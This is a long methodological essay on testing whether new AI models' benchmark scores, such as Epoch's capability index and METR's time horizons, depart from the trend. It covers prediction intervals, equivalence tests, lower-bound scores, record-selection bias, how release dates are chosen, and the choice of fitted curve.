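If two models' scores have independent errors and the same standard error, a, each 95% interval extends 1.96a to either side of the score, so the intervals just touch when the scores are 3.92a apart. The standard error of the difference is √(a² + a²), or about 1.41a. It is less than 2a because the two errors sometimes point the same way and partly cancel. The difference is therefore 3.92/√2 = 2.77 standard errors, for which p is 0.006. Intervals that just touch are strong evidence of a difference, and intervals that overlap a little are still fairly good evidence.

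Schenker and Gentleman made this argument in *The American Statistician* in 2001. When two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but when they do overlap, it may or may not be. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, offers a rule of thumb for independent averages: the intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p reaches 0.05. (An arm is the distance from the estimate to one end of the interval.)

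*Contrasting Diversity Values* reached the same conclusion through simulation, drawing 10,000 pairs of samples and counting how often their intervals overlapped. In its typical example, the 95% intervals overlapped in 99.46% of cases, so a reader who waited for a gap between the intervals before declaring a difference would have raised a false alarm in only about one in 200 comparisons, instead of the one in 20 that a 5% test allows. The same reader would also miss many real differences. In the simulations, 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test.

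Requiring that intervals not overlap is even stricter when models take the same tasks, because their errors partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.5, two scores whose intervals just touch differ by 3.92 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

Checking whether a model's error bar overlaps the confidence band around a trend line introduces two opposing errors. The check requires a gap larger than the sum of the two half-widths, which is too strict, as it is when comparing two models. But neither interval includes the scatter that comes from real differences between models, and omitting it makes the check too lenient. Which error is larger depends on the data, so there is no simple correction like Cumming's half an arm, and the analyst has to calculate the prediction interval.

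A related mistake is to test two models separately and compare the results. Suppose two companies release models in the same week as GPT-5.5 Pro, one 3.1 points above the trend line and the other 1.5 points above it. With a standard error of prediction of 1.24, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.26, and a newspaper reports that one company has beaten the trend while the other has only kept up with it. But the two models are only 1.6 points apart. Both are compared with the same line, so the uncertainty about the line cancels, and the standard error of the difference is 1.07 × √2, or 1.5 points. The gap between the models is therefore about one standard error, which is not unusual.

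*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes this mistake. A blog post with nearly the same title illustrates it with two experiments that give estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first estimate is significant, but the difference between them, 15 with a standard error of 14, is not significant.

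Two results can also fall far on either side of the threshold without differing significantly from each other. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most people would call very strong evidence. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the gap of 1.53 would be only 1.1 times its own standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

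### What a score inside the interval leaves open

GPT-5.5 Pro's score was inside the prediction interval, so the old trend could have produced it, but this doesn't show that it did. A guide by Greenland, Senn, Rothman and colleagues covers 25 common misreadings of p-values, confidence intervals and statistical power. One of the best known is reading a large p-value as support for "no effect".

Inverting the test gives the range of shifts from the old line that are compatible with the result. If models in April 2026 scattered around a level a fixed amount above the old line, the 95% interval for that amount is 2.33 ± 2.81 points, or −0.5 to +5.1 points. That is between about half a month behind the old trend and four and a half months ahead of it.

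Many kinds of acceleration fit inside it. Suppose that the rate of progress doubled on 5 March 2026, the day GPT-5.4 Pro came out. By 23 April the doubled rate would have had seven weeks to act and would have added only 1.8 points, which puts the expected score at 161.2. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. A doubling therefore fits the score better than the old trend does, by half a point against 2.3. Even a rate nearly four times the old one would fall within the 95% range. (How much this should change anyone's mind also depends on how plausible a sudden doubling was beforehand.)

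The test had little chance of detecting such a change. If the rate had doubled on that date, a model released seven weeks later would have scored outside the interval only about one time in four. For the test to detect a shift four times in five, the shift would have to be about 3.9 points, or three and a half months of progress. An analyst should work out how large a departure from trend a test could have detected before reporting that it found none.

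To claim that a model *is* on trend, an analyst needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the old trend stands until the data contradict it. In an equivalence test, the analyst starts by assuming that the model departs from the trend by a meaningful amount and asks whether the data rule that out. It works like this:

1. Before seeing the score, choose a margin, meaning the largest departure that would still count as "on trend".
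2. Test whether the shift could be as large as the margin upwards, and separately whether it could be as large as the margin downwards, each at the 5% level.
3. Call the model on trend only if the data reject both. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin on both sides.

For GPT-5.5 Pro, the 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 4.6 points. Calling the model on trend would therefore require a margin of more than four months, and a margin that wide would hide most of the differences at issue in the debate about acceleration.

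The problem is mainly the data, not this model. Even if GPT-5.5 Pro had landed exactly on the line, its 90% interval would have extended two months in each direction, so no single release on that date could have passed an equivalence test with a margin of two months or less. If the rate of progress doubles, models move one month further ahead of the old trend each month, so a test with a two-month margin could count a model as on trend even if the doubling had begun up to two months earlier.

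Averaging the residuals of several new models can give a more precise test than using one model. If k new models are released around the same date and their residuals scatter independently, the leading 1 in the formula becomes 1/k. The other two terms stay the same, because all k models are compared with the same uncertain line. For April 2026, the 90% interval would still extend about one month on each side even with an unlimited number of new models. Narrowing it further would require fitting the old trend to more models, or to models spread over a longer period.

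Until such a test succeeds, the accurate description of a point inside the interval is "not distinguishable from the old trend". It is best to add the range of shifts that remain possible, because the phrase alone sounds like good evidence of no change. Here the range runs from a slight lag to a lead of more than four months.

### Scores with wider error bars

The prediction-interval formula has no separate term for the new model's error bar because s already includes measurement error. Every earlier score missed the line partly because the model really was better or worse than the trend and partly because of measurement error, and the residuals contain both. If the new model's score is about as accurate as the earlier ones, the formula needs no extra term. Adding the whole error bar would count measurement error twice and make the interval too wide.

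A correction is necessary when the new score is less accurate than the old ones, as often happens with the strongest models. The analyst should then add only the extra variance. If a₀ is the typical standard error of the earlier scores and a₁ is that of the new one, the standard error of prediction becomes

√(s² × (1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Sxx) + a₁² − a₀²)

Epoch's 90% error bar for GPT-5.5 Pro is 5.9 points wide. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so dividing the width by 3.29 gives a₁ = 1.80. The same calculation for the earlier records, excluding GPT-5 because its fixed score has no error bar, gives a typical a₀ of 1.36. With these values, the standard error of prediction rises from 1.24 to 1.71 points, the prediction interval widens to 155.5–163.3, and the p-value increases from 0.09 to 0.21.

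This correction probably goes too far. The typical standard error is 1.36 points, which is larger than the 1.07-point scatter around the line. If the models' measurement errors were independent, the scatter should be at least as large as those errors, because they contribute to it. With 11 models, the discrepancy could be chance. It would also arise if neighbouring models shared much of their error because they were tested on the same benchmarks, since a shared error moves the line and the points together. Only the unshared part of the error belongs in the correction, so a reasonable p-value is between 0.09 and 0.21.

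The size of the correction also depends on how the index maker calculates the bars. In the July edition, the bar for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 158.4 to 170.3. It was twice as wide as in the later edition and much more lopsided, although the score differed by less than half a point. An analyst who took a₁ from one edition and a₀ from another would get a meaningless result.

### Scores reported as lower bounds

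METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call such a value censored because we know it is above a limit, but not how far above. If the limit is above the prediction interval, the model was above trend, whatever its exact score. If the limit is inside or below the interval, the result can't show that the model was on trend, because the true value might be far above the interval.

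An invented example shows how much the treatment matters. Suppose the old trend predicts a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% prediction interval of 4.8 to 30 hours, a factor of 2.5 each way. A rival hypothesis that progress has sped up predicts 24 hours, with the same relative uncertainty. METR reports "at least 16 hours".

An analyst who enters this as exactly 16 hours will conclude that it slightly favours the old trend, because 16 is a little closer to 12 than to 24 on a logarithmic scale. The analyst should instead compare how often each trend would produce a score of 16 hours *or more*. The old trend would do so about 27% of the time and the faster one about 81% of the time. The report is therefore about three times as likely under the faster trend, which is moderate evidence for acceleration that the analyst missed by treating the limit as a measurement.

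The same mistake can flatten a trend line. If an analyst enters several strong models at the limit of the task suite, progress appears to have slowed. Leaving them out also biases the line, because it excludes the best models for scoring well. Censored regression avoids both problems. It uses the probability of the observed score for each ordinary score, and the probability of any value above the limit for each censored score.

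METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos is itself uncertain. The 95% interval reached down to 8.5 hours, so the model's true horizon might be below 16 hours. An analysis of this result should allow for measurement error as well as censoring, which weakens the comparison with either hypothesis.

### Records that depend on one another

The formula treats the 11 earlier records as independent evidence about the trend, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computation to answer, so each pair largely reflects one advance. Models from one company also tend to share training methods, and therefore strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks.

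Records are also linked because each one has to beat the one before. If a model gets a high score by luck, the next few models may fail to exceed it and be left out of the table, even though they would otherwise have been records.

When neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign, the data contain less information than the number of models suggests, and the formula gives intervals that are too narrow. The table shows no clear evidence of this. The correlation between each residual and the next is about −0.3, but ten pairs are too few to establish much.

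A simple check is to repeat the test without the near-duplicates, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which leaves nine of the eleven records. The line becomes slightly steeper, mainly because GPT-5 Pro was the point furthest below the original line. The new line predicts a score of 159.7 for April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro's residual falls by about a seventh, from 2.3 to 2.0 points, and its p-value rises from 0.09 to about 0.12.

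## Which models and dates enter the trend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but its trend line uses only the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. An analyst has to decide which models and companies to include, when the trend starts and how to date each release, and all of these choices affect the line used to judge the next model.

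### Why record models score too high

Epoch AI and METR usually fit their trends to models that set a new record, because a line through every release would partly reflect how many small, cheap models companies had put out. But whether a model sets a record depends partly on its ability and partly on whether the test happens to include tasks that suit it. Luck has therefore raised the scores of record models more often than it has lowered them.

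Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day. Both have a true ECI of 160, but chance typically moves a measured score by 1.4 points. Only the higher score enters the list of records, and on average it is about 0.8 points too high. The problem grows with the number of contenders:

| Equally good models | Best score too high by (standard errors) | ECI points | Months of ECI progress | Time horizon too long by |
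|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 72% |

The ECI columns use a standard error of 1.36 points, which is typical of the earlier records, and the last column uses METR's historical error bar of a factor of two in either direction. Real contenders are rarely exactly equal, so the true overstatement is usually smaller. It is also smaller if the models share some of their errors, because a benchmark that suits all of them equally doesn't change which one scores highest. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ECI figures fall by about 30%.

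Still, near-ties are common at the top. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all came out between April and July 2026 and scored between 161.1 and 162.5, with 90% error bars about six points wide. Only the first two are records. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by only 1.9 points in that time. If each score had an independent error of 1.4 points, a model that was truly 1.9 points better than another would still score lower about one time in six.

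This bias often does no harm. A new record was selected in the same way as the records used to fit the trend line, so the shared error largely cancels. This is roughly the case for GPT-5.5 Pro.

The bias matters when the new model is not a record. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.15 points below the same line on its release in July, which looks like a month's lag. But if each record on the line had been the highest scorer of three equally capable models, the line would be too high by about that much, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be on trend.

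A new record can also rise above the trend line because the newest scores are noisier than the old ones. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, and more noise makes the overestimate larger. GPT-5.5 Pro's standard error was 1.8 points, compared with 1.36 for the earlier records. With five equally capable contenders, that difference would add half a point to a new record's residual. METR's horizons are more exposed to this problem, since their error bars widen as models approach the end of the task suite.

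More competition has a similar but small effect on the slope. If the frontier went from one clear leader to five equal contenders over three years, selection would add about 1.6 points to the latest records, raising a slope of 14 points a year by about half a point a year.

Commentators also select models, by writing about the ones that look surprising. Suppose five models come out in one spring, the old trend still holds, and a one-sided test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each model as above trend. If the models' residuals are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. An analyst who tests only the most discussed model should therefore allow for the other four.

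One good check for luck is to score the record-setting models again on new tasks, since luck on the old tasks won't carry over. METR did part of this in January 2026, when about a third of the tasks in its enlarged suite were new. The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all rose, by 7 to 55%, though they should have fallen if luck had been the main influence. The new mix of tasks evidently raised the scores by more than any loss of luck lowered them.

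Missing models can also change the list. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases, so its records are only records among the models it measured. If it skips a strong model, a weaker one that comes out later can enter the list as a record and pull the line down.

### Where the line starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each from a fit that starts in a different year. To see how much the starting year matters, suppose all three trend lines pass through 5 hours today, and a model with a 40-hour time horizon comes out in a year.

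| First year in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Line after a year | The 40-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours | 7 months ahead |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours | 1 month ahead |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 87 hours | 3 months behind |

The same model is far above one line and well below another. (METR's actual lines don't all meet at one point, but they separate just as quickly.)

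Which of the three lines is correct depends on the purpose. The first shows whether a model is ahead of the average pace since GPT-2 in 2019, and the last shows whether it is ahead of the much faster pace since 2024. Any model that keeps up with the 2024 line will soon be far above the 2019 line, but this gap reflects the acceleration already included in the 2024 line rather than a new one.

A later start makes the baseline more relevant to current models but leaves less data to estimate it. METR's original report suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points drove that estimate. Even the doubling time since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days in METR's January table, or growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year. METR gives no interval for the figure since 2024.

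Starting the trend line early is difficult because old models are hard to measure again. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR kept the old suite's scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the line from 2019 combines scores from the old and new suites.

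The new suite itself shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Adding newer models has changed the doubling time much less. In a chart by Poleg that runs to April 2026, METR's later fits give doubling times of about 188 days over all years and about 129 days since 2023.

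Moving the starting point by less than a year can greatly change the measured rate of progress. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. The best score rose by 11.2 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but by 15.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5, because the second period leaves out the 11 months in which the best score barely rose. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at its launch, which is a reason not to start there, but starting right after a plateau makes progress look faster.

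A straight line through many models is less sensitive to the choice of start date than a comparison of two endpoints. Starting the line for GPT-5.5 Pro three months later, with o1 instead of o1-mini, lowers the slope from 13.4 to 12.7 points a year and raises the model's residual from 2.3 to 2.7 points. An analyst should have a reason for the start date that doesn't depend on the new score, and should repeat the test with a few nearby dates.

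### One company or the whole field

Anthropic's models were behind the frontier on the ECI in late 2025 and overtook it in June 2026. The table below compares the company's best models with two lines. The first runs through the 11 records up to March 2026 and represents the whole field. The second is a least-squares fit to the first five Claude models in the table.

| Claude model | Release date | ECI | Residual from the field's line | Residual from Anthropic's own line |
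|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 146.9 | −4.9 | −0.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| **Fable 5 (in neither fit)** | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | **+1.4** | **+3.7** |

Fable 5 was 2.8 months ahead of Anthropic's own line but only 1.2 months ahead of the field's. (With just five models behind the company's line, its 95% prediction interval extends 4.5 points each way, so even the larger residual isn't clearly unusual.)

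Anthropic gained 15.6 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, a little over eight months, which is a rate of 22 points a year. The field's trend line rose 9.3 points in the same time. The other 6.2 points came from Anthropic moving from well behind the line to slightly ahead of it. That part of its growth can continue only if Anthropic keeps pulling further ahead of the field.

Todd suggested that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and may simply have caught up when it released Claude Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* found that the model was 5 to 7 months ahead of a line through Anthropic's models but only about one month ahead of the field, although the two comparisons also used different versions of the index.

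Todd saw a related effect in revenue. OpenAI had been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic by about ten times. Their combined growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025, and to an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Combined growth speeds up even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster one makes up a growing share of the total. Once Anthropic can no longer take customers from OpenAI, its growth may fall to that of the whole market.

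A trend line for a single company is still useful. If the claim is that Anthropic's AI tools have sped up Anthropic's research, the company's own past is a natural comparison, though its faster progress could also come from catching up with competitors. A company that improves faster than the field will eventually steepen the field's trend too, if it keeps up its pace after taking the lead. The models it releases after taking the lead are therefore much better evidence of acceleration than those it releases while catching up.

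### What counts as the release date

Moving a model's release date by a month changes its lead over the trend by exactly one month, however steep the line is.

*How good is Mythos?* dated most models by general availability but dated Mythos Preview by its system card, which Anthropic published with the announcement. Four weeks later, the model was still not generally available. If Anthropic had released it to everyone then, its estimated lead of about one month over the field would have shrunk to almost nothing. On Anthropic's own index, Todd counted six months of progress in two months, which is three times the usual pace. If the full release took another month, the same progress would span three months, which is twice the usual pace.

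Dating Mythos Preview by its announcement is defensible, but the comparison is fair only if the same rule applies to every model. Mythos Preview existed by then, and Bogaart and colleagues note that Anthropic's partners were already using it to find and fix software bugs before its public release. Other companies also give selected customers access weeks before a general release, but their models' dates on the trend line don't reflect that early access.

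The dating rule can greatly change how far a model sits from the trend line. OpenAI presented o3's benchmark results months before general availability, but Epoch AI's table dates the model to its release on 16 April 2025, which puts it 1.4 points above the line. A date three months earlier would put it 4.7 points above the same line, further than any of the 11 records. If companies start holding finished models back for longer, a trend based on general availability will appear to slow down even if the models improve as fast as before.

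Some dates are probably wrong. Epoch AI's data for the 17 records list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. A later Epoch table lists two versions of this model, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. The entry in the records data therefore seems to combine the September version's score with a May date, which would put the model four months too early. Because of that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, did not count as a record. Most differences between the two tables are smaller. The date of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, moved by nine days.

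### Adjusting for frequent releases

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes four ways of preparing the same scores before fitting a curve:

- The first uses only record models, each on its release date.
- The second uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- The third, called the daily maximum, gives every day the best score available on that day. On a chart it looks like a staircase, flat between records and vertical at each new one.
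- The fourth, daily interpolation, replaces the steps with straight lines from each record to the next.

Using named releases avoids most of the bias from selecting models with lucky scores, since a model enters because of its name rather than its score. Some selection remains because companies may save a new version number for a model that has turned out well. The list also covers only the three companies.

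More frequent releases can raise the daily maximum even when the underlying progress has not sped up. Suppose the score of the best possible model rises steadily by 14 points a year. If companies release a record-setting model every six months, each record is 7 points above the last, and the daily maximum is on average 3.5 points below the best possible score. If they release one every seven weeks, each record adds 1.9 points and the average shortfall is only 0.9 points. Switching from the first schedule to the second therefore adds an average of 2.6 points to the daily maximum, equal to about two months of progress.

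Interpolation removes this effect because the records from both schedules lie on the same steady line, as do the straight segments between them. A list of records has no steps either, but it gives more weight to periods with many records. For example, five of the 11 records behind the line for GPT-5.5 Pro came out in the last five months of the 18 that the line covers.

Daily data can make a trend look more precise than it is. Those 18 months contain 540 days, but the values come from only 11 models. Treating all 540 values as independent observations in the usual formulas would make the confidence band about seven times too narrow. When Epoch tested whether its results depended on particular data, it removed blocks of consecutive days, each a tenth of the series, rather than single days.

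Interpolation also can't show an ongoing pause, because drawing each segment requires the next record. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it was 1.4 points above the trend line for the field. By 1 September, no model in Epoch's data had beaten it, and the trend line had risen to 1.7 points above Fable 5's score. The daily maximum shows this lag, but a list of records or an interpolated series stops in June.

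Epoch's main conclusion, that progress sped up on three of its four measures, held for all four ways of preparing the data. But anyone who uses interpolation to test a single new model has to end the series at the last record before that model, because the interpolated values after that record already rise towards the new score.

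## Which curve is fitted, and on which scale

Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the last of the 17 record models in Epoch AI's analysis of whether progress had sped up. It scored 153.99 in that edition of the ECI. Suppose an analyst had fitted a curve to the 12 records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro and asked whether the new model was above trend. Least squares gives three different answers, depending on the type of curve:

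| Curve | Sum of squared residuals (12 records) | Prediction for Gemini 3 Pro | Residual | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 130 | 151.83 | +2.16 | 2 ahead |
| Two-piece line | 26 | 154.75 | −0.76 | half a month behind |
| Hyperbola | 80 | 156.12 | −2.13 | 1 behind |

The two-piece line fits best with its single bend at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The hyperbola gets steeper until it becomes infinite in October 2028. The same score is clearly above the first curve, close to the second and clearly below the third.

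### When a closer fit predicts no better

A hyperbola has three adjustable numbers and a straight line has two. The extra one lets the hyperbola follow the old scores more closely, and its squared residuals are almost 40% smaller. But it missed Gemini 3 Pro by practically the same distance as the straight line did, only in the other direction. Part of what an extra number fits is chance scatter, which won't repeat itself in the next model. (A curve with 12 adjustable numbers could pass through all 12 scores exactly, and its forecasts would usually be absurd.)

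The data also constrain some of these numbers only weakly. If the hyperbola becomes infinite in January 2030 instead of October 2028, the squared residuals grow by only 3%, but the prediction for Gemini 3 Pro falls by a full point.

Statisticians have two common ways to keep extra flexibility from winning automatically. One is to charge for it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is, apart from a constant,

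n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of adjustable numbers. Lower is better. A more flexible curve reduces the first term but increases the second, so it wins only if the fit improves by more than the charge.

The other way is cross-validation, in which the analyst hides some of the data, fits each curve to the rest and checks which curve best predicts the hidden part. The Gemini 3 Pro example is a cross-validation with one hidden score. It favours the two-piece line, but one prediction is too little evidence for choosing a curve.

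Epoch AI used the BIC to compare a straight line with a two-piece line through all 17 records from December 2021 onwards. The two-piece line has two more adjustable numbers, a second slope and the date of the bend, and with 17 scores the BIC adds a penalty of 2.8 for each. The bend reduced the squared residuals by about 42%, which outweighed both penalties, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the scores were nearly six times as probable under the two-piece line. Someone who had thought the two lines equally likely should now give the two-piece line a probability of about 85%.

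The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. When Epoch redrew the data at random and repeated the analysis, 90% of the slope ratios were between 1.3 and 3.1, and the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a similar but smaller change, growing 40% faster from October 2024.

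The rate before the bend is less reliable than the rate after it. It depends heavily on the scores of models from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are very uncertain. The two-piece line for Gemini 3 Pro leaves these models out, and it rises by only 1.2 points a year before its bend because GPT-4 held the record for most of that time. After the bend it rises by 16.2 points a year, close to Epoch's figure. The faster rate since 2024 is therefore fairly well established, but the claim that it is "almost twice" the old one depends on where the data start.

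A model released in 2026 is above trend only if it is above the steeper line that began in 2024. By April 2026, two years after the bend, a line that continued at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year would have been about 14 points too low, so a model that only kept up with the pace since 2024 would look 20 months ahead of it.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch's two-piece analysis did not consider that progress might speed up smoothly, with no bend at any particular date. Epoch AI filled this gap in April 2026 with eight candidate curves, in order of how fast they imply that scores will grow:

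| Curve | Score y at time t | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | A straight line, or a line with one bend if the BIC prefers it | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c × ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | 4 |
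| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. The trend line for these models can start higher than the line for other models and also rise faster.

Epoch fitted the curves to four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. On this logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the time horizon's doublings come exponentially faster. The third was an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, including its own FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

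The test imitated a forecaster who knows only the past:

1. Hide every score after a starting date, which was January 2024 for the time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.
2. Fit all eight curves to the remaining scores.
3. Use each curve to predict the hidden scores from the next six months, and calculate the typical error.
4. Reveal one more score, fit the curves again, and continue until the data run out. The curve with the lowest average error wins.

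Statisticians call this an expanding window. Epoch also calculated errors for the next release alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months, but it had decided beforehand to use the six-month period as the main test. Deciding beforehand is good practice, because an analyst with five sets of results could otherwise pick the one that favoured a preferred curve.

Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with one straight line from 2023 onwards. Across the three, the best description was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

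Epoch tested how stable the rankings were by leaving out one score or one block of days at a time and ranking the curves again. It counted a curve among the best-performing if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. On each measure where progress sped up, several curves that steepen over time also did well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It describes the method as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

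The six-month periods also overlap, and the tests on the ECI cover less than two years, so they contain fewer than four separate half-years. The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for models that didn't exist yet. At about the same time, companies used more computation to produce answers and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for success. The split shows roughly when progress sped up, but not which of these changes was responsible.

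The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch suggests that WeirdML showed no speedup because companies have not trained models for its restrictive conditions. If so, the acceleration may be narrower than an index of "capabilities" suggests. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speedup.

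### Curves that rise to infinity

Some people think time horizons are growing hyperbolically, which would put infinite horizons only a few years away. In 2025, an analyst claimed online that a hyperbola fitted METR's data much better than steady doubling did. A critic found that the comparison was unfair because the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but steady doubling to their logarithms, and had then judged both by their errors on the horizons. When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons, steady doubling had about half the hyperbola's total error. It also fitted better when both used logarithms. The analyst accepted the correction.

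The choice matters because the two ways of measuring errors give old models very different weights. In METR's earlier data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137. If errors are measured in minutes, giving GPT-4 a horizon of 19 minutes counts the same as giving GPT-5 one of 151, because both are off by about 14 minutes, even though the first is more than three times the actual value and the second is only 10% too high. A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

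Supporters of the hyperbola also have an argument that doesn't depend on how well it fits the data. People, too, fail more often at longer tasks, so once an AI model succeeds at least as often as they do at every task length, its horizon *relative to people* is infinite. This is reasonable, but it concerns a different quantity from METR's 50% horizon, which would stay finite. The relative horizon is also extremely sensitive to how well people do. One calculation put Claude Opus 4.5's at 444 billion minutes, but at only 36 minutes assuming that better-motivated people would have done twice as well on the longest tasks.

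*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, and lets ability follow a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart. The straight line reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and a horizon of 125 years in July 2032. The quadratic reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a specific date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption.

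A METR researcher replied that most of these curves would probably fit badly on models going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit best. When the author added the older models, the four curves still scored about equally, although a single smooth trend fit poorly around a visible bend in the older data.

### Curves that level off

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its inflection point is where it stops getting steeper, at half the ceiling's height. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 of METR's record models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, which means that the fastest growth on this curve was already over.

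The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's steady doubling. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes and fitted the sigmoid to minimise those errors, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. The same mismatch undermined the case for the hyperbola, but here it favours a slowdown. The sigmoid also had an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge all of this and say that the comparison isn't fair. They aimed only to show that a plateau was plausible.

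Later models provide a check on the simple sigmoid. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August, so the curve must pass through roughly 110 minutes at its inflection point in June. The ceiling is twice that, or about 220 minutes. Their sample ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and METR (2026) put its horizon about an hour above the ceiling, though the wide error bar included it.

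Claude Mythos Preview was much harder to reconcile with the curve. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's newer task suite than on the older one. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage would put it just under six hours, still below the 8.5-hour lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, which held up longer. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. The record score on the ECI rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, with no sign of flattening so far.

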